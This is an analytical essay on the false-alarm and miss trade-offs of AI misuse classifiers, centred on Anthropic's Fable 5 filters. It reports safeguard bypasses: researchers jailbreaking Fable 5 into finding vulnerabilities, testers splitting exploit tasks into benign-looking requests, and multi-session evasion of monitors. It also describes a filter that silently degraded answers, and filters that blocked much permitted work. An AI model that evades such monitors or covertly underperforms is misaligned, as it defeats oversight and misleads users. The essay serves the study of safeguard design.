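Several flags on one account can be strong evidence of an attack, even when a single flag is weak evidence. Suppose 20,000 accounts have 50 exchanges each, and ten of them belong to attackers who make ten attempts each. The classifier catches half the attempts and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, and its errors are independent.

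| Rule for acting on an account | Attackers caught | Harmless accounts caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one flag | 10 of 10 | about 494 | 2% |
| At least three flags | 9 or 10 of 10 | fewer than 1 | 99% |

Waiting for three flags removes nearly all the false alarms and misses almost no attackers, even with a classifier that misses half of the attempts. But it takes longer to catch them. On average, an attacker who keeps trying gets three attempts past the classifier before the third flag, compared with one before the first. Anthropic mentioned this approach when it announced its first classifiers, suggesting that it could watch for users who repeatedly set them off and investigate those users more closely.

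The 99% precision depends heavily on false alarms being spread evenly. Suppose that 40 of the harmless accounts belong to security researchers and the classifier flags 12% of their exchanges, while other users get fewer false alarms, so the total stays the same. About 38 of the researchers would then reach three flags, and precision would fall to about 20%. Requiring repeated flags filters out random errors, but not errors that recur because the classifier misjudges someone's profession. A developer could have human reviewers check such accounts as a last stage.

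Counting flags doesn't help if no single conversation looks harmful enough to flag. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested a detector for attackers who spread a task over separate sessions. Experts first list the components of each known type of attack. A language model then records which components the AI's replies supplied in each session, and the detector combines each user's records. It flags the user once the combined record covers a large enough share of any attack's components.

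On 336 test scenarios, a detector that judged each session separately had a precision of 96.2% but detected only 44.6% of attacks. Magnet detected 75.0%, and its F1 score of 84.0% implies a precision of about 95%. The test set was balanced. If that means half of the scenarios were attacks, the false-positive rates were about 1.8% for the separate-session detector and 3.6% for Magnet. At those rates, if one user in 1,000 were an attacker, only about 2% of either detector's flags would be correct. Magnet detects more attacks without improving precision, so its flags would still need checking.

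Magnet also can't flag a user until enough components have accumulated, and by then the AI has already supplied them. Components stay on a user's record permanently, including any that the language model records by mistake. Repeated or harmless sessions add nothing if the model reads them correctly, but a long-standing customer has more chances to accumulate mistakes than a new one.

Attackers can also adapt by splitting up their requests. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a monitor that looks for clusters of harmful requests across a user's conversations, and found that this tactic could still often evade it. Isak and Dressman assumed each attacker uses only one account. They suggest developers could link accounts through payment details, devices or internet addresses, but haven't tested this.

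## What do a false alarm and a miss cost, and where should the threshold sit?

The right threshold depends on the consequences of each error as well as how often it happens. *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that Gmail's spam filter sent 0.05% of good emails to the spam folder and let 0.1% of spam through. Gmail's developers accepted extra misses because users hate losing an important email but can delete spam in a second or two. A classifier that decides whether to restore access to a locked account should instead accept more false alarms and turn away some rightful owners, because letting in a hacker is much worse.

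### The threshold that minimises cost

Let p be the probability that an exchange is an attack, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the exchange has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should flag any exchange with more than a 1 in 1,001 chance of being an attack. This means accepting up to 1,000 false alarms (C_FN / C_FP) for each additional attack caught.

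It can therefore be right to treat an exchange as an attack even when it is probably harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) illustrates this with credit card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, refusing a legitimate one loses it $20, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. The bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%.

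Elkan also warns that people often measure different costs from different baselines. For a safety classifier, the cost of a miss is the harm from letting an attack through minus the harm that remains if the classifier flags it. If a flagged attacker still gets some help from a fallback model, the classifier has not prevented the harm from that help.

The rule assumes true probabilities, but a classifier's scores may not be accurate for real traffic. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on data in which half the exchanges are attacks, and its scores are accurate for that data. If attacks make up 0.01% of real traffic, Elkan's correction divides the odds by 9,999, so a score of 99% corresponds to a probability of only about 1%. To flag every exchange with more than a 1 in 1,001 chance of being an attack, the developer would set the threshold at a score of about 91%.

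A developer can set the threshold by capping one error rate instead of estimating the harm from each kind of error. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* gives a method for keeping the miss rate below a chosen limit, however many false alarms result. Choosing that limit still implies a judgment about how bad misses are compared with false alarms.

### Comparing filters by net benefit

Net benefit counts the attacks a filter catches and subtracts its false alarms, weighted by how bad they are relative to misses. With prevalence π, detection rate D and false-positive rate F,

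net benefit = πD − (1 − π)F × C_FP / C_FN.

Vickers and Elkin developed this measure for medical predictions in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They inferred how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm from the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who is willing to do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That is a threshold of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

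Suppose a million exchanges include 100 attacks. A strict filter detects 70% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, so it raises 70 true alarms and 500 false ones. A broad filter detects 95% and wrongly flags 1%, so it raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. The table gives each filter's net benefit in attacks caught per million exchanges, where flagging nothing always scores zero.

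| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Strict filter | Broad filter | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | −905 | −99,890 |
| 100 | 65 | −5 | −9,899 |
| 1,000 | 69.5 | 85 | −900 |
| 10,000 | 70 | 94 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 70 | 95 | 99 |

A decision curve plots these values against the threshold probability, with one line for each filter. The developer needs to know the cost ratio only well enough to tell which line is highest. Here the strict filter is best for ratios between about 7 and 380, the broad filter is best between 380 and about 198,000, and above that it is best to flag everything. A developer who insists on missing no more than 5% of attacks would choose the broad filter, and so would be treating a miss as at least 380 times as bad as a false alarm.

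If one miss is as bad as 200 false alarms, the broad filter is better than no filter, because it raises only 105 false alarms per attack caught, but it is worse than the strict filter. Switching from the strict filter to the broad one catches 25 more attacks but raises 9,499 more false alarms, or 380 for each extra attack. A filter's precision is an average over all its flags, so it can be well above the precision of the flags added by loosening the filter.

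*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that even a perfect classifier's net benefit depends on prevalence. The maximum here is 100 per million exchanges, but it would be 10 in a product with a tenth as many attacks, so the developer shouldn't compare raw net benefit between products.

Machine learning researchers more often report accuracy, which treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. For *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. As in the polygraph example, having no filter scores best on accuracy.

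### What a false alarm costs

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the flag triggers. If a simple question falls back to another model, the user may lose nothing, while a refusal always leaves them without the answer. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's own apps sent flagged Fable 5 prompts to an older model, while the API, which other companies' software uses to reach the model, refused them by default. Claude Code noted the switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so people testing Fable 5 had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. A weaker answer can do more harm than a refusal if the user mistakes it for the best available.

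The harm from a false alarm also depends on the subject of the request. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom, as beneficial work that looks dangerous. Blocking research like that could do far more harm than blocking a homework question. False alarms also burden some users more than others, and a mistaken ban or police report does far more harm than a lost answer.

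If people review the flags, that also takes time. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that developers typically need 10 to 20 minutes to inspect each alarm from software that scans code for bugs. If safety flags took as long, reviewing the strict filter's 570 flags would take 95 to 190 hours, and the broad filter's 10,094 would take about 1,700 to 3,400. Language models checked each bug alarm in 2 to 110 seconds for at most 12 cents, so automated review could greatly reduce the time people spend.

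Lost trust is harder to estimate. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. Such an answer can deprive the user of value, damage Anthropic's reputation, and weaken the argument that safety and helpfulness are compatible.

Frustrated users may also leave for a less guarded model. Stokel-Walker (2026) suggests in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* that a US government order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 could push companies towards weaker tools, Chinese rivals or workarounds that are harder to monitor. A filter that blocks much of a company's security work could have a similar effect on a smaller scale.

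### What a miss costs

Most missed attacks probably lead to nothing, because the user was curious, testing the filter or unable to use the answer. Even a capable attacker might have found the same information elsewhere. The cost of a miss should therefore include only the harm the filter would have averted:

The expected damage from a miss, C_FN, is the chance that the user is capable of an attack and would carry it out, multiplied by how much the model raises the attack's chance of success and by the damage a successful attack would do.

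The middle term changes over time. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks includes a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe before anyone else could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects it.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) may be the most detailed public estimate of these terms for biological weapons. It covers individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. It multiplies the number of people with various levels of training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would escape detection, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

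Righetti then supposes that AI systems without safeguards let another 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also help them plan an attack. His estimate of the chance that an attack causes an epidemic in a given year rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion. Since he gives each attack about a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, a 1% annual chance implies roughly one attack every 20 years.

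These figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the 14,000 deaths runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records, gave a median of 8,000 with a similarly wide range. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said AI's contribution is hard to measure because biological data are uncertain, conditions vary from place to place, and laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to write down. The chance that someone would act is no easier to estimate. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* asks whether a typical American mass shooter, who has no special expertise, would choose a bioweapon over a gun.

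Setting a threshold requires an estimate of the cost per missed attack, which depends on further assumptions. Suppose people have a trillion exchanges a year with such models, 0.01% of them are attacks of this kind, and stopping all of these attacks would avert the whole $100 billion. The average miss then costs $1,000, though nearly all misses cost nothing.

Some costs are easier to estimate. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) analyses language models that handle companies' security alerts, and uses the average cost of a US data breach, $10.22 million, as the cost of a miss. It calculates that full automation with an accurate model pays for itself if breaches happen less than about once every seven years. A company can compare that rate with its own breach history, but no developer has a comparable record of AI-assisted epidemics.

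### How low can precision reasonably go?

The case for tolerating very low precision is that a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm. An epidemic could kill millions of people, and nobody could undo it. A user who gets a weaker answer because of a false alarm can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, and the developer can fix the filter later. *Claude's Constitution* tells Claude to consider refusing some tasks even if only one in a million of the people asking could use them to cause harm. That guidance is for the model, not the classifiers, but applied as a classifier threshold it would imply that a miss is about a million times as bad as a false alarm.

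Broad filters can also let a developer release a model sooner. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and argues that the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. A biologist whose questions fall back to another model is no worse off than during a delay, but loses the access to the best model that a more accurate filter would have allowed. Anthropic's argument therefore holds as long as a more accurate filter is unavailable.

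On the other side, critics can object that a large enough harm estimate justifies any filter. Nobody can check whether a miss costs $1,000 or $1 million, and the developer that makes the estimate doesn't bear most of the cost of false alarms. Those costs are certain to occur. On a trillion exchanges a year, the broad filter would raise about 10 billion false alarms. They would cost $1 billion at 10 cents each, but $100 billion at $10 each, more than the $95 billion of harm the filter would avert at $1,000 per attack.

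The next table shows which option has the highest net benefit as the harm estimate grows by a factor of a million. The 10 cents might represent a fallback that usually gives a good enough answer, and the $10 might represent a refusal that interrupts paid work.

| Harm averted per attack caught | Best option if a false alarm costs 10 cents | Best option if it costs $10 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | Strict filter | No filter |
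| $100 | Broad filter | Strict filter |
| $1,000 | Broad filter | Strict filter |
| $10,000 | Broad filter | Broad filter |
| $100,000 | Flag everything | Broad filter |
| $1 million | Flag everything | Broad filter |
| $10 million | Flag everything | Flag everything |

A filter whose alarms are 99% false can be the best choice over a wide range of harm estimates, so low precision alone is a weak objection. But the critics are right that extreme harm estimates don't help a developer choose between filters. Once the best option is to flag everything, the classifier has no role, and the developer has to decide whether to offer the model for that use at all. The loss from a false alarm matters as much as the harm estimate, and a developer can measure it much more easily, for instance by comparing how often users finish their work with and without a fallback.

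False alarms can also cause harm of the same kind that the filter is meant to prevent. Stokel-Walker reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model, to find 271 vulnerabilities that it then fixed in the Firefox browser. Blocking that work would have left the flaws in place for attackers to find. Suppose a miss causes harm H, and a false alarm costs an ordinary amount c but also has a probability q of causing harm H by stopping a defender. The cost ratio is then

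H / (c + qH),

which can never exceed 1/q, however large H is. If one false alarm in 10,000 does this, the ratio stays below 10,000, and flagging everything is never the best option for the million exchanges. If one in 200 does, the strict filter beats the broad one at any harm estimate. This makes very broad filters harder to justify in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers do much of the same work, than in biology, though blocked vaccine research could have a similar effect.

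### Attackers who retry

The calculations so far treat each attack as a separate event. If an attacker needs only one answer and can try 20 times, the broad filter blocks all 20 attempts in 36% of cases and the strict filter in less than 0.1%, assuming the filter's errors are independent.

Banning an account at its third flag changes this, because the attacker then gets an answer only if one of the first three attempts succeeds.

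| What the attacker can do | Campaigns the broad filter stops | Campaigns the strict filter stops |
|---|---|---|
| Try once | 95% | 70% |
| Try 20 times, with no bans | 36% | under 0.1% |
| Keep trying until the third flag brings a ban | 86% | 34% |
| Do the same, then start again on a second account | 74% | 12% |

Retries can reverse the choice of filter. Suppose the 100 attacks in the million exchanges are five campaigns of 20 attempts each. Without bans, the broad filter stops about 1.8 of the five campaigns, with about 5,600 false alarms per campaign stopped. The strict filter raises far fewer false alarms in total, but it stops so few campaigns that the ratio is about 125,000 per campaign stopped. If users are banned at their third flag, the ratio falls to about 2,300 for the broad filter and 290 for the strict one, and the strict filter is again a reasonable choice for a moderate cost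 ratio. These figures ignore the harm of banning innocent users, which would be much greater with the broad filter.

Real attempts are not independent, and a dangerous project usually needs many answers rather than one. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes measuring how long it takes to get past the safeguards. Paid testers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many they get against the hours they spend. In the main test, a tester who would have been banned keeps the account but has extra time added to the score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

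### Attackers who give up or go elsewhere

Time matters because attackers have limited patience. Clymer and colleagues combine the testers' results with expert estimates of how long attackers would persist, then compare the risk from releasing the guarded model with the risk from not releasing it.

In a simple example with invented numbers, a project takes 300 days without AI and 100 days with an unguarded model, and half of the attackers still trying give up every 70 days. Of 100 people who start, about 5 would finish without AI and 37 with the unguarded model. If getting past the safeguards adds 120 days, about 11 would finish. The safeguards would then avert about 26 of the 32 extra attacks that the unguarded model makes possible, even though everyone who persists eventually gets all the answers. They could not avert more than 32, because attackers would finish sooner without the model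 if the safeguards added more than 200 days.

Clymer and colleagues assume that a fixed number of people start each year, but a filter with a strong reputation might discourage people from starting, which would make the filter look worse in the developer's own data. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false and suggest making estimates cautious to compensate, but warn that too much caution would be "crying wolf" and burden developers needlessly.

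Suppose the broad filter deters 90 of the 100 attacks in every million exchanges. It now catches 9.5 of the remaining ten and still raises about 10,000 false alarms, so its precision falls from 0.94% to 0.095%. If a miss does as much harm as 1,000 false alarms, the filter's net benefit is 89.5 when the deterred attacks are counted, but 9.5 − 10 = −0.5 when they are not. A developer who sees only the second figure might remove the filter, and the 90 attacks might then return.

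That calculation assumes the deterred attackers gave up. If they got the same help from another model, the filter moved the harm without averting it. Let s be the share of deterred and blocked attacks that succeed just as well elsewhere. The net benefit is then

99.5 × (1 − s) − 10,

which reaches zero when s is about 90%. The filter is therefore worth having only if at least a tenth of the attacks it deters or blocks have no good substitute.

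Other models can clearly fulfil some of the requests that a classifier blocks. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same ones. It still trained a new classifier to block the technique, and this classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. Blocking those vulnerability searches would prevent almost no harm, so the extra false alarms are worthwhile only if the wider "safety margin" also stops requests that other models can't fulfil.

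## What happened when a leading model was released with deliberately broad filters?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters that it knew would block many harmless requests. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the filters lifted. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier fired, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice.

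The biology filter was especially broad. Anthropic later wrote that the filter blocked almost all biology queries at launch. Yet in the launch announcement, it reported that fallbacks across all topics occurred in under 5% of sessions on average. Both statements can be true if few sessions involve biology.

A filter that flags nearly every biology question does little to separate dangerous ones from harmless ones. Attackers account for about the same share of its biology flags as they do of all biology questions. If they send 1 in 10,000 biology questions, the filter's precision on biology is also about 1 in 10,000.

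The 5% figure counts sessions, so it is hard to compare with rates per exchange. If sessions had 50 exchanges each and 5% of them had a fallback, the share of exchanges that fell back could be anywhere from 0.1% (one in each affected session) to 5% (all of them). If one session in 1,000 contained a real attack, at most 2% of the sessions with a fallback would contain one. But the reported figure was "under 5%", and if the true rate was 2%, up to 5% of the sessions with a fallback could contain an attack.

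### The safety margin

Anthropic explained its approach to cybersecurity on 30 June. The classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of software exploits. They also block ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders do. The "safety margin" covers further requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful. Fable 5's margin was much larger than in any earlier Anthropic launch.

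The margin catches some harmful requests that a narrower filter would miss and gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier gives a plainly harmful request a score of 0.9, and a jailbreak can disguise the request well enough to lower its score to 0.6. A threshold of 0.8 would let the disguised request through, while a threshold of 0.5 would catch it. But the lower threshold would also flag every harmless request scoring between 0.5 and 0.8.

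Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the safety report published with the model, explains that the company prioritized the filters' robustness and coverage so it could launch sooner, and planned to improve their precision afterwards. The company also no longer trusted its older biology filter, which blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. Well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research that doesn't mention weapons, and the new model was much better at such research.

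Early tests of the cyber filters were encouraging. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. When an outside partner sent single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

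Users soon found that the filters also flagged harmless requests. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* described the filters as apparently quite sensitive but accepted Anthropic's right to use them. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that triggered a fallback "sometimes comically" broad. In cases collected by Noqta, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz saw the word "cancer" flagged as a biosecurity risk, the researcher Mike Famulare triggered a fallback by typing "Hello", and some job seekers couldn't get help with CVs that contained titles like "Application Security Architect".

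These anecdotes can't show how often such errors happened. A filter on almost all biology would probably flag "cancer". A flag on "hello" is more surprising, but the classifiers also read memory and files, so something other than the greeting may have triggered it.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5 launched with a fourth filter, aimed at people using the model to develop rival frontier models. It targeted work such as building pretraining pipelines, distributed training systems and AI chips. Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Unlike the other filters, this one was designed to make the model less effective without telling the user.

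Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The 0.05% refusal rate of Constitutional Classifiers++ is a separate figure, from a trial on traffic to an older model, Sonnet 4.5. Neither figure describes Fable 5's cyber and biology filters.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days of launch, after an outcry from researchers. Willison (2026) reproduces the company's explanation that visible safeguards take longer to build because they have to withstand probing, while invisible ones can be narrower and ship quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. A spokesperson told Fortune that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

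When a fallback is visible, an attacker knows the last wording failed and can keep rewording until the notice stops appearing. A developer can respond by widening the safety margin, but this causes more false alarms. Without a notice, the attacker has to work out whether a poor answer came from the filter or from the model's own limits.

But a hidden false alarm does more harm than a visible one, because a researcher may build an experiment on the weaker answer. If it does ten times as much harm, a visible filter could raise up to ten times as many false alarms without doing more harm overall. Outsiders also couldn't check the claim of "very few" false positives, because affected users had no way of knowing they had received a weaker answer. Complaints about "Hello" and "cancer" must have come from the visible filters, although Noqta presents them as evidence against invisible ones.

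The 0.03% estimate is also inconclusive, because it is a flag rate that includes any correct flags and averages over all users, including those who never train a model. If AI developers made up 1% of traffic and accounted for all the flags, 3% of their traffic would be flagged.

### Nineteen days offline and a new cyber classifier

On 12 June, three days after launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The order followed the report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

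Anthropic thought the technique had produced only borderline behaviour and exposed none of the model's unique abilities. All the models it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. The company still trained a new classifier against the technique before access returned on 1 July.

The episode shows a drawback of wide margins. The more harmless behaviour a developer blocks, the more ways there are to bypass the filter without reaching anything dangerous. Outsiders may still see each bypass as a broken safeguard, which gives the developer a reason to widen the filter again.

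Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model might still give information too vague to help an attacker. It did not report how much the classifier increased false alarms during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure also covers only one technique, and the tests of Llama Guard showed that a classifier can catch nearly all of one kind of attack and almost none of another.

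The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, also tested the old and new safeguards. By Anthropic's account, its researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to tell how much protection the new classifier added in return for the extra false alarms.

Some users thought the returning model had become less intelligent. paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that an outside benchmarking group retested it and found that the model itself had not changed, but that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

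### Rewriting the biology filter

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in much more detail. They consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier.

Fable 5 could now explain lab results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and give clinicians more help. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research.

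The timing supports Anthropic's argument for launching early. The new filter arrived 59 days after the launch, within the "weeks or months" that the company said a delay would have lasted. Fable 5 was offline for 19 of those days, so users in other fields had it for about 40 days before it was ready for everyday biology. This comparison assumes the new filter would have taken as long to develop without a launch. It might have taken longer, since feedback from real users can help find false alarms.

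The 85% reduction in flags doesn't show whether the filter now misses more attacks. Suppose a million biology questions include 100 from attackers, and the launch filter flagged all million. An 85% cut leaves 150,000 flags, which could include all 100 of the attackers' questions or none of them.

| | Flags | Attacks flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch filter | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
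| New filter, missing no attacks | 150,000 | 100 | 0.067% |
| New filter, missing half of attacks | 150,000 | 50 | 0.033% |

Precision improves in both cases. Anthropic gave no detection rate from before or after the change. It said only that it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research. Some loss of detection might be acceptable in exchange for 850,000 fewer false alarms, depending on the size of the loss and the harm from each miss.

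Anthropic also changed its description of the 85% reduction, from all biology-related fallbacks in August to fallbacks on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine in September. If professional research accounted for 20% of the original fallbacks and remained blocked, an 85% cut in the elementary ones would reduce the total by only 68%. The two descriptions agree only if professional research was a very small part of the total, or if fallbacks on it fell by a similar proportion.

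### Fewer cyber alarms in Fable 5.1

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. It also says Claude Code users can expect around 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Interventions include correct alarms, but the two figures should be close if attacks are rare.

A bigger problem for interpreting the 60% is that Anthropic changed the rules as well as the classifier. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but not to write exploits for them or search compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to do. Under the June rules, blocking a search for vulnerabilities in source code was correct. If such searches made up half of the old interventions, allowing them would cut interventions by 50%, and the rest would have to fall by only a fifth for the total reduction to reach 60%. Anthropic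 said the rule change explained part of the reduction, but not how much.

The new rule also permits most of what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do. So for two months, programmers faced extra false alarms from a classifier built largely to stop something Anthropic later allowed. Letting defenders find flaws in their own code is probably the better policy, because weaker models could find the same flaws.

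Anthropic measured the reduction against Fable 5's previous safeguards, and the July classifier had already made cyber false alarms more common. If the classifier had raised them by half, a 60% reduction would leave them only 40% below their level at launch.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the model's classifiers got the maximum score on the company's own set of harmful cyber requests. On defensive coding tasks, they blocked significantly less than Fable 5's classifiers, but more than those of Opus 5, which is less capable at cyberattacks. The company kept a wide safety margin because the new model had stronger cyber abilities.

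These comparisons use realistic material, but they share a weakness. Anthropic drew the examples for the vulnerability-finding tests from traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged, and a language model labelled them. The tests exclude requests that the probes missed, so they may overstate detection. The labels also depend on how well the language model applied Anthropic's policy.

Gray Swan, an outside security company, tested the filters more directly by running an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries. The attacker got useful information on only two, both dual-use. Even with no successes in 100 harmful queries, its true success rate on that kind of query could be as high as about 3%.

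Trajectory Labs, another testing company, spent roughly 74 hours trying to reproduce exploits for known vulnerabilities. In ten sessions, its testers split a task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four sessions led to a working exploit, but only after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5.1 allowed each request, so even a classifier that applied those rules perfectly to every exchange would have let them through. Widening the margin enough to block such requests would also block ordinary explanations and bug fixes.

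Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the filters' interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

### What the filters did to benchmark scores

Testers can also measure false alarms by counting how often the filters interrupt benchmark tasks that aren't attacks. On Toolathlon, a set of office, e-commerce and research tasks, Fable 5.1's classifiers intervened in 15 of 324 trials (4.6%), sending 11 to a fallback model and ending the other four.

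On ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled version and documentation, 72% of the episodes in one set of tests included at least one fallback, though the fallback model completed under 1% of turns. If each turn had an independent 1% chance of a fallback, an episode of about 127 turns would have a 72% chance of including at least one. The task may also trigger a classifier trained to stop people from searching compiled programs for flaws. An average of 5% of sessions could therefore include very different fallback rates for someone asking a quick question and someone running an agent for hours.

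The clearest comparison is on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests engineering and scientific work at the command line. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1, the same model without the filters, scored 60.9%. The measured gap is 5.1 percentage points, but given the standard errors, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about ten. paddo attributes the gap to cyber safeguards interrupting tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The biology filter may also be responsible for some of it, because the benchmark includes computational biology.

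The gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same benchmark was about three points. The difference between three and five is well within the noise, but even a larger gap would not necessarily mean more false alarms. As the main model improves, users lose more each time the system falls back to an older one, so their total loss can grow even if fallbacks become less frequent.

Independent testers of Fable 5 had the same problem. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th. If blocked questions were counted as wrong in the lower score, the filters blocked about 40% of the questions the model would have answered correctly.

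On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its filters sent to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. These figures imply that the filters interrupted about 15% of tasks. Even without the filters, Fable 5 would probably still have ranked below GPT-5.5, which scored 24.0%. If Fable 5 had kept its seven-point lead over Opus 4.8 on the interrupted tasks, its overall score would have been about 23%.

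In Anthropic's comparison, Fable 5 scored 17.1% on AutomationBench and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%, but some of that increase may come from how the test treated safeguard interventions. Fable 5 got zero on any task where a safeguard intervened, while Fable 5.1 was not subject to that rule. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that no score fully solves this problem, because a test without the filters measures a model that the public can't use.

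### The missing figures and the November pause

Anthropic's announcements from June to September report several changes in the number of alarms, but they don't give the precision of any of Fable 5's filters or estimate how common attacks are. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether one in ten fallbacks was justified or only one in 10,000.

From launch, the company kept traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. Reviewers could roughly estimate the filters' precision by reading a random sample of a few hundred fallbacks, but they would first have to decide whether blocks in the safety margin count as errors.

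Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November with the same split into two versions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes strong cyber and biology safeguards on the public model, and expanded verification programmes through which organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz reviewed the release's system card two days later in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

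Three weeks after that release, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

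## Which users bear the false alarms?

A filter's average false-positive rate doesn't show which users get the false alarms. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, and each user has 20 harmless exchanges a day, or 7,300 a year. If the errors were spread evenly, each user would get three or four false alarms a year. If they all fell on one in every 200 users, say the biologists and security staff, those users would get about two a day and everyone else would get none.

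In the second case, 99.5% of users could truthfully say in a survey that the filter had never interrupted them. The other 0.5% might stop using the model for their work, and if they did, the false-positive rate would fall to zero without any improvement in the filter.

To check whether errors are concentrated on a few accounts, a developer could count how many accounts get at least one flag in a year. About 97% would if errors were spread evenly, compared with 0.5% in the concentrated case. No AI developer appears to have published such a count.

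### Fable 5's fallbacks by subject and product

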